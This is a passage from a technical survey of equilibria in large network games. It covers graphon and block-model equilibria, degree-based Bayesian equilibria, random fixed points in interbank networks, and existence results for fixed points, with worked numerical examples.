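and their solution is m_1 ≈ 0.62 and m_2 ≈ 0.34. If friendships ignored group membership, one equation would be enough and the groups would choose 0.57 and 0.37. Homophily widens the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.28, because each group mostly responds to itself. It also lowers the school's average slightly, from 0.417 to 0.410. Majority students lose contact with the keener group, and there are three times as many of them.

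Parise and Ozdaglar divide by n instead of by degree, so q_kl w_l takes the place of π_kl in their equations. One of their examples has four communities of equal size. Everyone has a = 1 and may choose any action from 0 upwards, and β is 4 or −4. Solving the four equations with their link probabilities gives these actions:

| Community | Share of population a member is linked to | Action, β = 4 | Action, β = −4 |
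|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1.93 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 24.5% | 6.77 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.39 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5% | 1.59 | 0.85 |

Better-connected communities are more active under complements and less active under substitutes. Community 2 stands out because its members are linked to one another with probability 0.8, so its own activity feeds back on it.

### A continuum of types

On a general graphon every type may face a different aggregate, so the unknown is a function. Let s(x) be the action of a player of type x. In Parise and Ozdaglar's normalisation, that player faces the aggregate

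z(x) = ∫ W(x, y) s(y) dy,

where the integral runs over all types y from 0 to 1. An equilibrium is a function s such that, for every x, s(x) is the best response to z(x). Parise and Ozdaglar write this as s = BWs. The operator W turns a profile of actions into a profile of aggregates, and B turns aggregates into best responses. Neuman and Tuschmann use the same composition for a finite network, with a matrix in place of the integral. To work with neighbour averages instead, one divides z(x) by ∫ W(x, y) dy, the share of the population that neighbours type x. This share has to be positive.

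The equation contains the earlier ones as special cases. If W is constant, z(x) is the same for all types, so a single number determines the equilibrium. If W is constant on rectangles, z(x) takes one value per group, and the equation reduces to the K equations.

The street graphon, W(x, y) = min(x, y) × (1 − max(x, y)), is a case in which the function can be written down. Let a = 1 for everyone, and suppose actions have no upper limit. With complements, all actions are positive and the equation is s(x) = 1 + βz(x). For this particular W, differentiating z twice gives −s, and z is zero at both ends of the street because players there have no neighbours. The integral equation therefore becomes a differential equation, s″ = −βs with s(0) = s(1) = 1. For β between 0 and π², its solution is

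s(x) = cos(√β(x − ½)) / cos(√β/2).

With β = 3, a player at the midpoint chooses 1.54, a player at 0.1 chooses 1.19, and players at the ends choose 1. With β = −3, the cosines become hyperbolic cosines and the midpoint falls to 0.71. The upper limit on β is π² because the largest eigenvalue of W is 1/π². As β approaches that limit, the actions grow without bound.

The dependence problem arises here too, since players know which links have formed. Parise and Ozdaglar also use a matrix norm to deal with it. For networks drawn from any graphon, they bound the norm of the difference between actual links and link probabilities, divided by n. The bound is √(4 log(2n/δ)/n), and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ once n is large enough. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.21 for 1,000 players and 0.008 for a million. For an Erdős–Rényi graph with p = 0.1, the sharper matrix results give about 0.019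 and 0.0006 in the same units. The general bound is therefore roughly ten times larger, but it still tends to zero.

### Random fixed points and bank networks

The reduction does not require the components of the system to be chosen actions. Any large system will do if each component depends on the others only through an aggregate. Kavitha, Saha and Juneja (2018), in *Random Fixed Points, Limits and Systemic risk*, prove a theorem of this kind for n small nodes and one big one. The state of small node i satisfies

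X_i = f(G_i, X̄_i, η_i X_b).

Here G_i is a random shock to node i, X̄_i is a weighted sum of the other small nodes' states, X_b is the state of the big node, and η_i is the random strength of the big node's influence on node i. The big node's state also depends on an aggregate of the small nodes' states.

Each small node j gives a random share of its total weight to the big node and splits the rest equally among the small nodes it links to. The weights a node *sends* therefore add up to 1, whereas a neighbour average requires this of the weights a player *receives*. On a dense Erdős–Rényi graph the difference is small, because most nodes have similar numbers of incoming and outgoing links.

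The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The functions are continuous and take values between 0 and some finite limit.
- If D_j is the number of small nodes that j links to, the sum over all j of |1/D_j − 1/(np)| tends to zero with probability 1.
- A node's state changes by at most σ times the change in the aggregates, with σ no greater than 1. If σ equals 1, the average share of weight that goes to the big node must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

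Under these assumptions, all the aggregates X̄_i converge to the same number with probability 1. Each X_i then converges to a value that depends only on this number, the state of the big node and node i's own random draws. The n + 1 equations reduce to two, one for the small nodes' aggregate and one for the big node's. The link probability p does not appear in either equation, just as it does not appear in m = Φ(m). The convergence holds for each realisation of the links and shocks, so the statement is quenched.

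*Random fixed points, systemic risk and resilience of heterogeneous financial network* (Saha and Kavitha, 2021) extends the theorem to two groups of small nodes and a big one. Three equations then describe the limit, which now depends on the link probabilities within and between the groups. The more general of the paper's results allows several fixed points. It assumes that the limit system has a fixed point in which all members of a group face the same aggregate, and it caps the total weight that flows into each group and the big node. Under these conditions, any sequence of fixed points, one for each n, has a *subsequence* that converges to a fixed point of the limit system.

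The restriction to subsequences is natural when the limit equation has more than one solution. If both 0.2 and 0.8 solve it, the chosen fixed points could lie near 0.2 for even n and near 0.8 for odd n. The even and odd subsequences would then each converge, but the whole sequence would not. Saha and Kavitha show that the whole sequence converges under a stronger condition on feedback that makes the fixed point unique at every n and in the limit.

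Saha and Kavitha's proof, which does not use matrix norms, treats finding a fixed point as minimising the distance between a point and its image. They then apply a version of the maximum theorem, a result about how the solutions of an optimisation problem change with its parameters, to show that the minimisers converge as n grows.

They call the condition on the D_j their most restrictive assumption. It holds for independent links with a fixed p, because the degrees then stray from np by about √(np) and the sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the model requires the number of neighbours to grow in proportion to n, whereas the matrix bound works when it grows only slightly faster than log n. In a population of a million, the model would need tens of thousands of neighbours per player, while the matrix bound would need a few dozen.

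Both papers apply the theorem to banks that owe one another money. What a bank can repay depends on what its own debtors repay, so the repayments form a fixed point, known as a *clearing vector*. A stripped-down version shows the limit equation at work. Every small bank owes 1, of which 0.2 goes to the big bank and 0.8 to other small banks. Outside business leaves half the small banks with 0.6 in hand and the other half with a loss of 0.2. If each small bank receives x̄ from the others, and the big bank pays them nothing, then

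x̄ = 0.8 × [½ min(0.6 + x̄, 1) + ½ max(x̄ − 0.2, 0)].

The solution is x̄ ≈ 0.53. The lucky banks repay everything and the unlucky ones repay 0.33. If all their debtors had paid in full, the unlucky banks would have received 0.8 and repaid 0.6, so other banks' defaults reduce their repayments by almost half.

An example from Saha and Kavitha shows that small networks can behave quite differently from the limit. Three banks owe money in a ring, and none owes anything to the big bank. Suppose each owes 5, the first two have lost 1, and the third has earned 2. Repayments of (1, 0, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 4) are all consistent, because each bank can pay more if the bank that owes it money does. Adding a fourth bank that owes half its debt to the big bank leaves a single solution. In a large random network, many banks have such links, so extra repayments shrink as they circulate.

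Kavitha and colleagues conclude from their limit equations that a big bank with strong links to the small ones can stabilise them even when it suffers shocks itself, but the small banks may not stabilise the big one. Saha and Kavitha study a cautious group that lends to a more aggressive one. For some interest rates, shocks and taxes, a small amount of lending between the groups benefits both, and otherwise it benefits only one. Their simulations agree well with the limit even for networks of moderate size.

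### A game played over time

*Mean Field Games* (Delarue, 2018) extends the reduction to a dynamic game on an Erdős–Rényi graph with fixed p. Each player's position moves randomly, and the player can steer it. Steering lowers the player's payoff, as does being far from a target that depends on the average of some function of the neighbours' positions. The unknown in the limit is the distribution of positions at every moment, rather than a single number. In equilibrium, if players expect a certain path of distributions and steer optimally, the distribution of their positions must follow that same path. The link probability does not appear in the limit, just as it does not appear in m = Φ(m).

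In one special case the path comes down to a single number again. Suppose the target is 0 until the final time T, and at time T it is the neighbours' average of g(position), where g is a decreasing function. If M is the mean final position in the population, the equilibrium condition is

M = e^(−T) × (mean starting position) + e^(−T) sinh(T) × E[g(final position)].

The final position is M plus random terms whose distribution does not depend on M, so M is the only unknown. For T = 1, the two coefficients are 0.37 and 0.43.

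Delarue shows that, for almost every realisation of the graph, the distribution of positions in the finite game converges to that of the limit game. The theorem assumes that the targets are bounded and do not change too sharply, and that the limit game's *master equation* has a smooth solution. This equation describes how optimal steering depends on a player's position and on the population's distribution. Delarue works with the first-order conditions that any equilibrium must satisfy, and does not address whether the finite game has an equilibrium.

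As in the static case, the proof has to show that neighbour averages are close to the population average even though the players' positions depend on the links. Delarue squares the difference between the two averages and expands it into terms, each a product of two players' bounded quantities and a coefficient that depends only on the graph. The main coefficients count the neighbours two players have in common, and for most pairs this number is close to np². Since the other factors are bounded, how they depend on the links doesn't matter. The estimates in the proof give a mean squared error of order 1/√n, and so a root-mean-square error of order n^(−1/4). The matrix norm gives the faster rate of 1/√n, but the counting argument needs only elementary probability. More recent work on dynamic games studies large sparse networks. For example, *Mean Field Games* (2026), which has the same main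 title as Delarue's paper, constructs ε-Nash equilibria from strategies that do not require players to know the state of the whole population.

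## When players know only how many neighbours they have

The reduction to m = Φ(m) allows players to know the whole network. In a dense network this knowledge helps little, because nearly everyone's neighbour average is close to m. But a player with only two neighbours would benefit from knowing what those two will do. One equation can still describe the equilibrium if players have to choose before they find out. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of students planning a career in diplomacy, who can guess roughly how many people they will deal with but decide how many languages to study long before they know who those people will be.

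Players know their own degree and the degree distribution P(d), the share of the population with d neighbours, but not who is linked to whom. A strategy assigns an action to each degree or, if players also differ in their costs, to each combination of degree and cost. It is a *symmetric Bayesian equilibrium* if following it maximises each player's expected payoff when everyone else follows it too. Players take this expectation over their neighbours' possible degrees and costs, so the equilibrium condition applies to average payoffs, not to payoffs on the realised network.

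"Symmetric" means that players with the same degree and cost behave alike. Galeotti and colleagues argue that this assumption is not very restrictive. In a very large population whose links form without regard to players' identities, players of the same degree face the same decision, and that decision has only one solution if payoffs are strictly concave in a player's own action.

### The degree-weighted equation

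Suppose each player either acts or does not. *Diffusion, Strategic Interaction, and Social Structure* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) presents a version in which acting has a private cost c_i for player i and brings a benefit v(d, θ), where d is the player's degree and θ is the chance that any given neighbour acts. The player acts if the benefit is at least c_i. Let H(d, θ) be the share of degree-d players for whom this is true.

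It remains to find θ, and here it matters that a neighbour is not a typical member of the population. Take 1,000 players, half with two neighbours and half with eight. The first half have 1,000 link ends between them and the second half have 4,000. Someone who follows a random link therefore arrives at a player of degree 8 with probability 0.8, although only half the players have that degree. In general, a neighbour has degree d with probability dP(d)/d̄, where d̄ is the mean degree. Such a neighbour acts with probability H(d, θ), so

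θ = Σ_d [dP(d)/d̄] H(d, θ).

Every symmetric equilibrium gives a θ that solves this equation, and every solution gives a symmetric equilibrium. There may be several solutions.

Let costs be uniform between 0 and 10, and let a player act if the cost is at most 1 + dθ. Players here respond to the expected *number* of acting neighbours, not to the neighbour average. A share (1 + 2θ)/10 of degree-2 players act, and a share (1 + 8θ)/10 of degree-8 players. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the equation becomes

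θ = 0.2(0.1 + 0.2θ) + 0.8(0.1 + 0.8θ) = 0.1 + 0.68θ,

so θ = 0.3125. Participation is 16.25% at degree 2 and 35% at degree 8, which makes 25.6% for the population as a whole. A neighbour is more likely to act than a random player because neighbours tend to be well connected and well-connected players act more. Weighting the two degrees equally would give θ = 0.2 and put participation at 14% and 26%, well short of the right answer.

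The correction is smaller if degrees vary little. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, a neighbour already has one link, to the player we started from, and each of its other possible links forms with probability p. Its expected degree is therefore about one more than the population mean, which matters when the mean is 2 but makes almost no difference when it is 200.

The same equation also describes how a behaviour spreads. In Jackson and Yariv (2005), in *Diffusion on Social Networks*, some players start with a new behaviour, and in each period everyone best-responds to the previous period's adoption rate. A player with two neighbours can only see none, half or all of them adopt, but the model gives every player the average rate instead. Sadler, in *Economics of Networks*, explains that this amounts to drawing each player's neighbours at random from the population again each period. According to Jackson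 and Yariv, in *Diffusion of Behavior and Equilibrium Properties in Network Games*, the steady states of such a process correspond to the equilibria of the static game. The static game is easier to defend because its players don't know who their neighbours are.

### Who does more

Participation in the worked case rises with degree. An extra neighbour who does nothing leaves a player's incentives unchanged, while one who acts strengthens the incentive to act under complements and weakens it under substitutes. The player's expectations about the other neighbours stay the same, as long as the player's own degree carries no information about theirs. Galeotti and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, actions in any symmetric equilibrium never fall with degree if the game has strict complements and never rise with degree if it has strict substitutes.

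With substitutes, suppose players act if their cost is at most 5 − dθ. The equation is then θ = 0.5 − 0.68θ, so θ is about 0.30. Participation is 44% at degree 2 and 26% at degree 8, and a neighbour is now *less* likely to act than a random player.

The argument fails for neighbour averages, because an idle extra neighbour pulls the average down. If the benefit of acting is linear in the average, degree has no effect and the degree distribution drops out of the equation. If the benefit is curved, degree matters because the average varies less in a larger neighbourhood. Suppose θ = 0.5 and the benefit is the square root of the neighbour average. This function is concave, so variation lowers the expected benefit, which is 0.50 with one neighbour, 0.60 with two and close to 0.71 with very many. If the benefit is instead the square of the average, variation raises the expected benefit, which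 falls from 0.50 with one neighbour to 0.375 with two and close to 0.25 with very many. Well-connected players therefore act more in the first game and less in the second, although both games have complements.

Galeotti and colleagues find that expected payoffs never fall with degree, under either complements or substitutes, if players benefit from their neighbours' actions, an idle neighbour has the same effect as no neighbour, and neighbours' degrees are independent. This is because a player with an extra neighbour can copy what a less connected player does and do at least as well. Under substitutes, the players with the most neighbours have the highest expected payoffs even though they contribute least.

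### Changing the degree distribution

In the worked case with complements, the degree distribution enters only through one number, the average degree of a neighbour:

r = E[d²]/E[d] = mean + variance/mean.

The equation is θ = 0.1 + 0.1rθ, as long as nobody's participation reaches 100%. If everyone has five neighbours, r is 5 and participation is 20%. If half have two and half have eight, the mean is still 5, but r is 6.8 and participation rises to 25.6%. Sadler states the general result for complements, which is that spreading out the degrees without changing their mean increases adoption if d × H(d, θ) is non-decreasing and convex in d. Here d × H(d, θ) = (d + d²θ)/10, which meets both conditions.

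This becomes extreme when the degree distribution has a very long tail. Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014), in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, simulate games on *scale-free* networks, in which the share of players with degree d falls roughly as d^(−2.5). Each player has at least 3 neighbours and at most about √n. When the number of players grows from 10,000 to a million, the mean degree rises only from about 7.5 to 8.5, but r rises from about 17 to 55. The growth in r helps explain a result in *Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2017) that coordination games on infinitely large scale-free networks have equilibria with some participation, however weak the incentive to act.

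Under complements, the equilibrium θ rises if the distribution of *neighbours'* degrees shifts upwards and participation rises with degree. But giving some players more links need not shift that distribution upwards, and can lower θ. Suppose the degree-2 players in the worked case gain two neighbours each, so that half the population has degree 4 and half has degree 8. A neighbour now has degree 8 with probability two thirds instead of 0.8, so the average degree of a neighbour falls from 6.8 to 6.67, and θ falls from 0.3125 to 0.30. The players who gained links act more (22% instead of 16.25%), but the degree-8 players act slightly less (34% instead of 35%), so comparing only the population's degree distributions before and after would wrongly suggest that everyone acts more.

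With substitutes, players of a given degree can act more when their neighbours have higher degrees, because each neighbour becomes less likely to act. Galeotti and colleagues show this in the *best-shot* game, where a player gets 1 if they or any neighbour acts, and acting costs 25/64. If each neighbour acts with probability θ, a player of degree d acts when (1 − θ)^d, the chance that no neighbour acts, exceeds the cost, and is indifferent when the two are equal. Suppose a neighbour is equally likely to have degree 1 or 2. In equilibrium, degree-1 players act and degree-2 players don't, so θ is 1/2. Now suppose a neighbour is equally likely to have degree 2 or 3. Degree-2 players now act with probability 3/4 and degree-3 players never act, so θ falls to 3/8. Degree-2 players are indifferent because the chance that neither neighbour acts is (5/8)² = 25/64.

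### When neighbours' degrees are related

This analysis uses the same θ for every player, which assumes that well-connected and poorly connected players draw their neighbours from the same pool. The assumption holds in the limit for Erdős–Rényi graphs and, under suitable assumptions on the degrees, for the configuration model, but it often fails in real networks. Galeotti and colleagues cite evidence that co-authors and film actors with many connections tend to work with others who have many, while well-connected internet routers tend to link to poorly connected ones.

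Even random linking can produce a relation between neighbours' degrees in a finite population. In a population of 1,000 with a mean degree of 5, randomly pairing link ends would give two players with 200 neighbours each about 200 × 200/5,000 = 8 links to each other, but a simple network allows only one. Their remaining links must go elsewhere, mostly to players with fewer neighbours. This is why the simulations cap degrees at about √n. Jackson and Yariv say that formally justifying the degree weights requires an infinite population.

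When neighbours' degrees are related, each degree needs its own θ, so the single equation becomes one equation per degree. The table gives the solutions for the worked case, to show how much the relation matters. In the third row, each neighbour's degree is set equal to the player's with probability one half and is otherwise drawn with the usual weights.

| Who links to whom | Degree 2 acts | Degree 8 acts | Everyone |
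|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 only to degree 8 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Independent | 16.25% | 35% | 25.6% |
| Half of neighbours matched by degree | 15% | 40% | 27.5% |
| Each degree only to itself | 12.5% | 50% | 31.25% |

If players tend to avoid linking to others of their own degree, almost nothing changes, because degree-8 players have so many link ends that three quarters of their neighbours still have degree 8. A tendency to link to players of the same degree matters far more, because it concentrates the feedback among players who respond strongly to it.

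When players sort by degree, actions also need not rise with degree. Suppose a player who acts gains the number of neighbours who act minus a cost between 0 and 1, and everyone links only to players of the same degree. Then any assignment of actions to degrees is an equilibrium, including one in which players of degree 3 act and players of degree 4 do not, because the players of each degree play a separate coordination game. Galeotti and colleagues also construct a case with complements in which almost everyone has a large degree, the few degree-1 players link only to these hubs, and the few degree-2 players link only to each other. The degree-1 players do more than the degree-2 players because their one neighbour is extremely active.

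### When the graphon equation gives the same answer

In a graphon equilibrium s, a player of type x responds to z(x) = ∫ W(x, y)s(y) dy. The degree-weighted equation has only one unknown. The two agree if link probabilities factor. Let κ(x) be the expected share of the population that neighbours type x, and let κ̄ be its mean. If

W(x, y) = κ(x)κ(y)/κ̄,

then z(x) = κ(x)θ, where θ = ∫ κ(y)s(y) dy / κ̄ is the degree-weighted average action. Type then matters only through expected degree, and whom one links to depends on their degree and not on one's own.

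The worked case fits this form. It has two groups of equal size, with link probabilities of 0.008 within the first, 0.128 within the second and 0.032 between them. Members of the first group are linked to 2% of the population and members of the second to 8%. Everyone has the linear-quadratic payoff (0.1 + 10z)x − x²/2, where z is the sum of neighbours' actions divided by n, as in Parise and Ozdaglar. The graphon equilibrium actions are 0.1625 and 0.35. These are the same numbers as before, but they are now levels of action instead of shares of players who act.

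A graphon equilibrium assumes a continuum of players, but it can also be an exact or approximate Bayesian equilibrium of the finite game. Suppose n players each know the graphon and their own type, but not the links or the other players' types. If the others play s, a player of type x expects an aggregate of (n − 1)/n times z(x), because the other n − 1 players are random draws. With a linear-quadratic payoff, only this expected value matters, since the aggregate enters the payoff linearly. So the graphon equilibrium is exactly a Bayesian equilibrium at every n if the sum of neighbours' actions is divided by n − 1, and is one up to an error that vanishes as n grows if the sum is divided by n. This holds even if link probabilities do not factor, provided that players learn nothing beyond their type. For more general payoffs, Parise and Ozdaglar show that the graphon equilibrium is an ε-Bayesian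 Nash equilibrium under suitable regularity conditions.

The three descriptions therefore agree fully only if the payoff is linear in the aggregate, the link probabilities factor, and the players' only useful information is their expected degree. If players see their actual degree, they respond to that instead. This makes little difference in a dense network, where a player who expects 200 neighbours will usually have between 170 and 230, but it can matter more in a sparse one, where a player who expects two may well have none or five.

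The graphon for players along a street doesn't factor, because players near the middle link to one another more than their degrees alone imply. With a = 1 and β = 3, the degree-weighted equation still gives 1.54 for the player at the midpoint, which agrees with the graphon equilibrium to two decimal places. With β = 9, close to the upper limit of π², it gives 12.3, while the graphon equilibrium is 14.1. Degree alone is a good summary when feedback is weak, but it becomes less accurate as feedback strengthens because small differences in who meets whom compound over many rounds of influence.

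### When players can see the network

Suppose the players in the worked case have made their choices and then see the network and what their neighbours did. A degree-2 player with a cost of 2.5 stayed out because the expected benefit was 1.625. If both neighbours turn out to act, acting would have brought a benefit of 3, so the player has a regret of 0.5. Other players acted and find that none of their neighbours did.

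These mistakes don't become rarer as the population grows. In a large network from the configuration model, the number of acting neighbours of a degree-d player follows a binomial distribution with d draws and probability θ. About 6% of degree-2 players and 11% of degree-8 players would want to switch. With costs uniform on [0, 10], average regret at degree d is dθ(1 − θ)/20, which is 0.02 at degree 2 and 0.09 at degree 8. The population average stays at 0.054 as the network grows. The Bayesian equilibrium is therefore not an asymptotic Nash equilibrium of the game in which players know the network, even if only average regret has to vanish. Finding the equilibria of that game on a sparse network requires other methods.

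Average regret falls when players have more neighbours and each neighbour counts for proportionally less. If every degree is multiplied by 100 and each acting neighbour adds 0.01 to the benefit instead of 1, expected benefits stay the same and average regret falls to 0.0005. But a denser network does not remove the regret caused by a wrong assumption about who links to whom. If players link only to others of the same degree but choose as though degrees were independent, the benefit of acting is 0.3 lower than expected for the less connected players and 0.3 higher for the others. Average regret is then 0.0045 however dense the network is.

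Knowing the network also changes the equilibria. With full information, the best-shot game on a star has two equilibria, one where only the hub acts and one where all the outer players act and the hub doesn't. Players who know only their degrees have a single symmetric equilibrium, in which the hub doesn't act. Galeotti and colleagues also consider adding a link between two stars with five outer players each. Before the link is added, there is an equilibrium where only the two hubs act, and total payoffs are 12 − 2c. Linking a hub to an outer player of the other star leaves this equilibrium intact. Linking the two hubs destroys it, and the highest remaining equilibrium total is 12 − 6c, because one hub stops acting and its five outer players have to act instead. Statements about degree distributions can't capture this difference.

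Some of this variety returns if players know their neighbours' degrees as well as their own. Under complements, an equilibrium can then exist in which only pairs linked solely to each other act. Each member of such a pair knows that the other has no other neighbours, so they can coordinate, while players with two neighbours stay out. Actions therefore fall with degree, even though degrees are independent and payoffs satisfy all the conditions under which actions would rise with degree if players knew only their own. An equilibrium in which actions rise with both a player's own degree and the neighbours' degrees also still exists.

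Cimini and colleagues studied which equilibria players reach on an actual network when they repeatedly best-respond to their neighbours' last actions. For the best-shot game, they used Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks of 10,000 players. Half the players started out acting, and a tenth could revise their choice each round. Play settled into many different Nash equilibria, which generally differed from the degree-only prediction. Still, as predicted, participation fell as the network became better connected, and players with more neighbours were less likely to act. But players with the same degree could make different choices, because in a Nash equilibrium of this game a player acts exactly when no neighbour does.

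## When a fixed point exists

There are three standard ways to prove that the equation m = Φ(m) has a solution. One relies on continuity, another allows ties between best responses but needs convexity, and the third needs best responses that never decrease as m increases.

### Continuous best responses

If Φ is continuous and maps [0, 1] into itself, then Φ(m) − m is at least zero at m = 0 and at most zero at m = 1, so it equals zero at some m in [0, 1], which is a fixed point. In the linear game, the best response is still continuous after it is cut off at 0 and 1, so a fixed point exists for every β, however large.

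With K groups, the unknown is a list of K numbers. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set of such lists into itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The set must be bounded because, if actions had no upper limit, identical players with a = 1 and β = 1 would need m = 1 + m, which has no solution. Convexity is also needed, since a quarter turn maps a ring onto itself but moves every point on it. Brouwer's theorem also applies directly to the n actions in a finite network, so the linear game has an exact Nash equilibrium on every such network.

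On a graphon the unknown is a function, and boundedness no longer guarantees a convergent subsequence. For example, if types alternate between 0 and 1 in ever narrower bands, the profiles do not converge, because halving the width of the bands changes the actions of half the population. The aggregates do converge, because a player who averages over many narrow bands faces almost the same z as if everyone had chosen 1/2.

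Schauder's theorem guarantees a fixed point for a continuous map from a closed convex set into a *compact* part of that set, where compact means that every sequence has a subsequence that converges within it. Averaging over a graphon provides this compactness. Carmona and colleagues use this argument for static graphon games, assuming that the quantity players average over is bounded and that the strength of feedback is limited. They note that Schauder's theorem does not show that the equilibrium is unique.

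Parise and Ozdaglar also use Schauder's theorem. They assume that payoffs have continuous derivatives and are strongly concave in a player's own action, so each player has exactly one best response. They also assume that marginal payoffs change at most in proportion to changes in the aggregate, and that each player's set of permitted actions is closed, convex and contained in a bounded set common to all players. In the published version, they drop the common bound when feedback is weak enough to make the best-response map a contraction.

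### Ties between best responses

If several actions are equally good, Φ(m) is a set of possible averages, and an equilibrium is an m that belongs to Φ(m). Kakutani's theorem gives conditions for such an m to exist when m is a list of numbers, and Fan and Glicksberg extended the theorem to functions. The sets Φ(m) must be non-empty and convex. Also, if a sequence of aggregates and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limiting action must be a best response to the limiting aggregate. Continuous payoffs ensure this last condition.

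Otsuka's existence theorem for graphon games is built on this result. Its main conditions are:

- Each player's set of permitted actions is non-empty, convex and compact in a suitable sense.
- Payoffs are continuous in the player's own action and the aggregate.
- Payoffs are *quasi-concave* in the player's own action. For a single number, this means that the payoff never rises again once it has fallen, though it may have flat stretches.

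Technical conditions also restrict how payoffs and action sets vary across players. The size of the permitted actions must have a finite average over the population, but no single bound has to hold for every player.

The proof maps each profile g to the set of profiles in which almost every type best-responds to the aggregate it faces under g. Quasi-concavity makes this set convex, because any action between two best responses is also a best response. The set of all permitted profiles is compact, so the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem yields an equilibrium, a profile that belongs to its own set of best responses.

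Unlike Parise and Ozdaglar, Otsuka does not assume that payoffs are differentiable or strictly concave, or limit how sharply marginal payoffs change. Otsuka also allows asymmetric graphons and actions that are whole functions, such as spending plans over time, rather than numbers or short lists. The theorem covers finite networks as a special case, so when action sets are convex and payoffs are quasi-concave, exact equilibria exist both in the limit and at every n.

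Otsuka gives an example with a flat-topped payoff that Parise and Ozdaglar's assumptions exclude. When the aggregate is z, every permitted action between λz and λz + 1 is a best response. Suppose W equals 1 everywhere, λ is 0.5 and actions range from 0 to 2. If everyone chooses the same action s, each player faces z = s. Every s from 0 to 2 lies between 0.5s and 0.5s + 1, so each gives an equilibrium. There are also many equilibria in which players choose different actions.

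Otsuka's theorem extends an earlier one by Rokade and Parise, which also needs only continuity and quasi-concavity but covers only actions that are single numbers. Neither theorem provides a way to find the equilibria. *Graphon Games with Multiple Equilibria* gives methods for finding them in two classes of games, those with low-rank graphons and polynomial best responses and those with block models and finitely many actions.

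### Rising best responses

A fixed point exists even if Φ is discontinuous, as long as Φ never decreases. Such a function can jump up, but it would have to jump down to go from Φ(m) > m to Φ(m) < m without a fixed point in between.

To prove that a fixed point exists, let m* be the least upper bound of all m with Φ(m) ≥ m. For any such m, Φ(m*) ≥ Φ(m) ≥ m because Φ is nondecreasing, so Φ(m*) ≥ m*. Applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(Φ(m*)) ≥ Φ(m*), so Φ(m*) is also one of these values and cannot exceed m*. Therefore Φ(m*) = m*. Tarski's theorem extends the argument to lists and functions, where one profile is higher than another if no player does less in it and at least one does more.

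Actions also need not form an interval. Suppose each of n players on a finite network either buys a product or doesn't, and wants it only if enough neighbours have it. At first nobody has bought it, and then players who want to buy do so one at a time. Nobody wants to reverse a purchase, because later purchases can only strengthen the reason for it. The process therefore stops after at most n purchases, at an exact equilibrium. *Pure ϵ-equilibrium in random games* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) lists supermodular games, a general class of games with complements, among those that always have a *pure* equilibrium, in which nobody randomises.

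### A falling response with a jump

Suppose identical players either act (x = 1) or refuse (x = 0), and receive x(0.3 − z). Opening a market stall might work like this if a stall is profitable only when fewer than 30% of the owner's neighbours have one. In the limit, z equals m for every player, so they all act if m is below 0.3, all refuse if it is above 0.3, and are indifferent if it equals 0.3.

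If all players had to choose the same action, there would be no equilibrium. If everyone acts, m is 1 and each player should refuse. If everyone refuses, m is 0 and each player should act. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because Φ jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.3, and Tarski's does not apply because the jump is downwards.

Allowing ties solves the problem. At m = 0.3 any share of the population may act, so Φ(0.3) is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which contains 0.3. In equilibrium 30% of the players act and 70% refuse. One can write this split as a mixed strategy with weights 0.3 and 0.7, but in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* such weights are the shares of players who choose each action, not the probabilities with which each player chooses them.

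The convexity here comes from the size of the population. A single player's options, 0 and 1, do not form a convex set, so Otsuka's theorem doesn't cover the game. Otsuka leaves open for which graphons one can drop convexity, but notes that earlier work does so, under certain conditions, when W equals 1 everywhere, which is the case of a single aggregate. Carmona and Podczeck (2021) state in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* that the existence theorems of Schmeidler and Mas-Colell for games with a continuum of players need no linear structure on the actions.

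If players could choose any x between 0 and 1, the payoff would be linear in x and Otsuka's theorem would apply. Everyone choosing 0.3 would then be an equilibrium, and it would also be an exact equilibrium on every finite network where each player has a neighbour. Any difficulty in finite networks therefore comes from restricting actions to 0 or 1.

### The split on a finite network

In a finite network, the neighbour average can rarely be exactly 0.3 for every player. A player with d neighbours can have that average only if d is a multiple of 10, which rules out about nine players in ten when degrees are large and varied. If a random 30% of the population acts, a player with 100 neighbours has a 9% chance that exactly 30 of them act. So only about 1% of players would be exactly indifferent.

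Equilibrium only requires players who act to have a neighbour average of at most 0.3 and players who refuse to have one of at least 0.3. Suppose all 1,000 players are linked to one another and 300 act. Each player who acts sees 299 of 999 others acting, which is just under 0.3, and each player who refuses sees 300 of 999, which is just over. This is an equilibrium because no player wants to switch, even though none is indifferent.

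This game has a pure equilibrium on every undirected network, because it has a *potential function*, a single number that rises whenever a player makes a profitable switch. Here the potential is

P = 0.3 × (total degree of the players who act) − (number of links between players who act).

When a player with d neighbours starts to act and k of those neighbours are already acting, P changes by 0.3d − k, which is d times the player's gain of 0.3 − k/d. If nobody acts at first and players make profitable switches one at a time, each switch raises P by at least 0.1. P can never exceed 0.6 times the number of links, so the process ends after at most six times as many switches as there are links. Nobody can then gain by switching.

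The argument needs influence to run both ways. Suppose three players form a ring in which each watches only the next, and acts exactly when that player refuses. If the first player acts, the second must refuse, so the third must act. But the third watches the first, who acts, so the third must refuse, which is a contradiction. Assuming that the first player refuses also leads to a contradiction, so there is no pure equilibrium.

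### When the limit has an equilibrium and the network does not

Pure equilibria can also fail to exist on undirected networks if players want different things. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, by Pei, Cao and Zhang, studies three types of player who choose among a fixed number of options. A *conformist's* payoff is the number of neighbours who make the same choice, and a *rebel's* is the number who choose differently. *Stubborn* players never change their choice.

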